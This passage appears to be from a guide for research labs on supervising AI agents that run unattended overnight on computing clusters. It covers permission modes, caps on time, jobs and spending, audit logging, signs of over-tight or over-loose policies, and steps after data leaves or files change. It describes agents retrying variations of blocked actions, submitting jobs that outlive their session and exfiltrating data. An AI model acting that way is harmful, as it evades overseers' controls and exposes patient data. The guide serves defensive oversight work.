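| The same action on another night | Same answer | Possibly a different answer |
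| Likeliest disappointment | The agent lacks a permission it needs | A harmful action gets through |

The Kempner Institute recommends "don't ask" for unattended runs. This mode suits work whose steps are known in advance, such as running one tested script with 20 different thresholds. The allow rules can name that script, so the agent can do little else.

An allowlist is less strict than it looks when the agent has to write new code, because the agent then needs a broad allow rule for Python. Auto mode is therefore safer for open-ended work, as long as a stricter safeguard than the reviewer protects whatever the lab cannot replace. Repeated blocks do not end an unattended run, so an agent can keep trying variations of a blocked action all night.

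Both modes depend on the container. Anthropic makes a similar point about the Claude Code development container, which it publishes so that an agent can run unattended without approval of each action.

The cluster's rules may already restrict unattended agents. The University of Arizona prohibits unapproved loops, unattended agents, and agents that start other agents on their own. CHTC, the high-throughput computing center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tells users not to leave agents running unattended for long on the shared machines where they submit jobs.

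### Caps on time, jobs and spending

A cap stops a run that has gone wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Time is the easiest to cap on a cluster, because Slurm ends the job when its limit expires, whatever the agent is doing. But that limit covers only the job the agent runs in. Any other jobs the agent submits continue after its session ends, so each needs its own time limit, and the account needs a maximum number of jobs.

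Other facilities cap the rate of agents' activity. On a mailing list for cluster administrators, Sayed (2026, *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*) described limiting how many processes an agent may start, putting timers on its cycles, and keeping a backup of critical and clinical data that no agent can reach. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting how quickly an agent may send commands to instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago.

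Spending needs its own cap because an agent can use a lot of paid model time while using little of the cluster. Docker's *Budget*, part of the documentation for its agent software, gives an example that limits a run to 50 cents, 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 10 minutes. The run stops at the first limit it reaches, and a message names that limit. Docker sets no limits by default.

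None of these caps prevents a quick mistake. An agent can delete a folder in its first minute, well within every budget. A cap can also end a run halfway through writing a file, and somebody may later analyze the incomplete data. To prevent this, the lab's scripts should write to a temporary name and rename the file only when it is complete.

To choose the numbers, the researcher starts with a short supervised run under the same limits. She first uses manual mode and notes every prompt, because an unattended agent might be refused those actions. She adds allow rules only for actions that are necessary and safe. Then she watches the agent run for half an hour in the mode she will use overnight.

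If that half hour costs $4, an eight-hour night should cost about $64, and a cap of $100 leaves room for more expensive stretches. An estimate from an unrestricted session could be far too low, since Davidovich and colleagues saw costs rise so much under the strict policy. The first unattended run should last only an hour or two.

### What to log and what to watch

Du and colleagues advise facilities to keep a searchable log of every tool call, its arguments and its return value. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that the log should record who started the task, which approvals the action needed, where it sent data and what it changed.

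Return values can contain the data itself, so OpenAI advises organizations to keep the record of decisions and remove or minimize sensitive content. The lab can keep a complete log of an agent that reads only the atlas, but any log that might hold patient averages needs the same protection as the averages. Both logs should be stored where the agent cannot write.

Four numbers are worth a look every week or two:

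| What to watch | Sign that the policy is too tight | Sign that it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts approved | She approves every request of one reversible kind | She keeps refusing requests that a deny rule could stop |
| Blocks per session | The same harmless action fails again and again | Test actions that should fail now run |
| New standing grants | People create many to escape the prompts | A grant covers an interpreter or outlives its project |
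| New hosts | Several people need the same missing site | Nobody can explain why the agent contacted a host |

Labs can compare their own block rates only roughly with published figures. Vorwerck reports that auto mode denied at least one action in about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto. If half of a lab's sessions include blocks, the cause might be vague requests, missing packages or a reviewer that lacks information about the lab's systems. Blocks can also be a sign that work needs checking. On the tasks in *Permission Denied* that required a different solution, failed runs had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones.

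The log may not show the clearest sign that a policy is too tight. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less governed tools. A student might run the agent on a laptop with a personal account, or copy files out of the container to work on them elsewhere. The lab's log would then show fewer sessions and fewer blocks, which could be mistaken for success. Comparing the log with the provider's usage records helps if the student still uses the university's account. Asking the student what gets in the way is better, because work done through a personal account appears in neither.

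A policy can also be too loose even when the log contains few blocked actions and no alarming entries. If the checksums show that an original file changed, or a colleague finds files that nobody remembers creating, the limits have failed.

### When data has left or files have changed

The first minutes matter because the agent may still be working. The lab follows this order:

1. **Stop the agent and its jobs.** Closing the terminal may leave a batch session running, and canceling that session leaves any jobs it submitted.
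2. **Revoke standing grants and credentials.** This includes the notebook account and every key that the agent could read, even if nobody knows whether it used them.
3. **Preserve the logs.** The lab copies the agent's saved conversation, the scheduler's records and the proxy's log to a folder that the agent cannot reach. It also lists the damaged files and their dates, which restoring them would overwrite.
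4. **Restore the files.** Someone checks the restored copies against the saved checksums and reruns any analysis that read the altered versions.
5. **Notify the data's owner.** The lab reports what left, when it left and who received it, as far as anyone knows.

Steps 1 and 2 are separate because completing one does not complete the other. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave an access token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already underway. For example, a stolen notebook key would still work after the agent had shut down.

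Step 4 does not help if data has left, because "disclosure has no undo", as UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* puts it. The lab can ask the recipient to delete the data but usually cannot verify the deletion. The lab should notify the hospital without waiting for a long restoration or a complete explanation, because the hospital may have its own duties toward the patients and its agreement may set a deadline. Someone in the lab should check the agreement for a deadline before the first session.

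The logs help show whether a transfer was completed or only attempted. If the proxy refused the connection, the data probably stayed where it was, and the lab has a flaw to fix rather than a breach. An agent can help reconstruct what happened, but it should work on copies of the logs, and people should check its conclusions against the scheduler's and proxy's own records. The lab may also need to tell the cluster's staff. The University of Arizona expects researchers to help investigate incidents, and staff there may stop an agent that appears unsupervised before they know what its user intended.

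OpenAI recommends practicing the response before giving agents broad autonomy, including a drill where an agent tries to send out sensitive data. The lab can do this in an afternoon with a dummy file and a harmless job. The drill should assume that the postdoctoral researcher is asleep or on a plane, since that is when her overnight runs happen. Her colleagues normally cannot cancel jobs under her account, so they need the cluster's emergency contact, her job numbers and a contact at the notebook company who can disable the agent's login.
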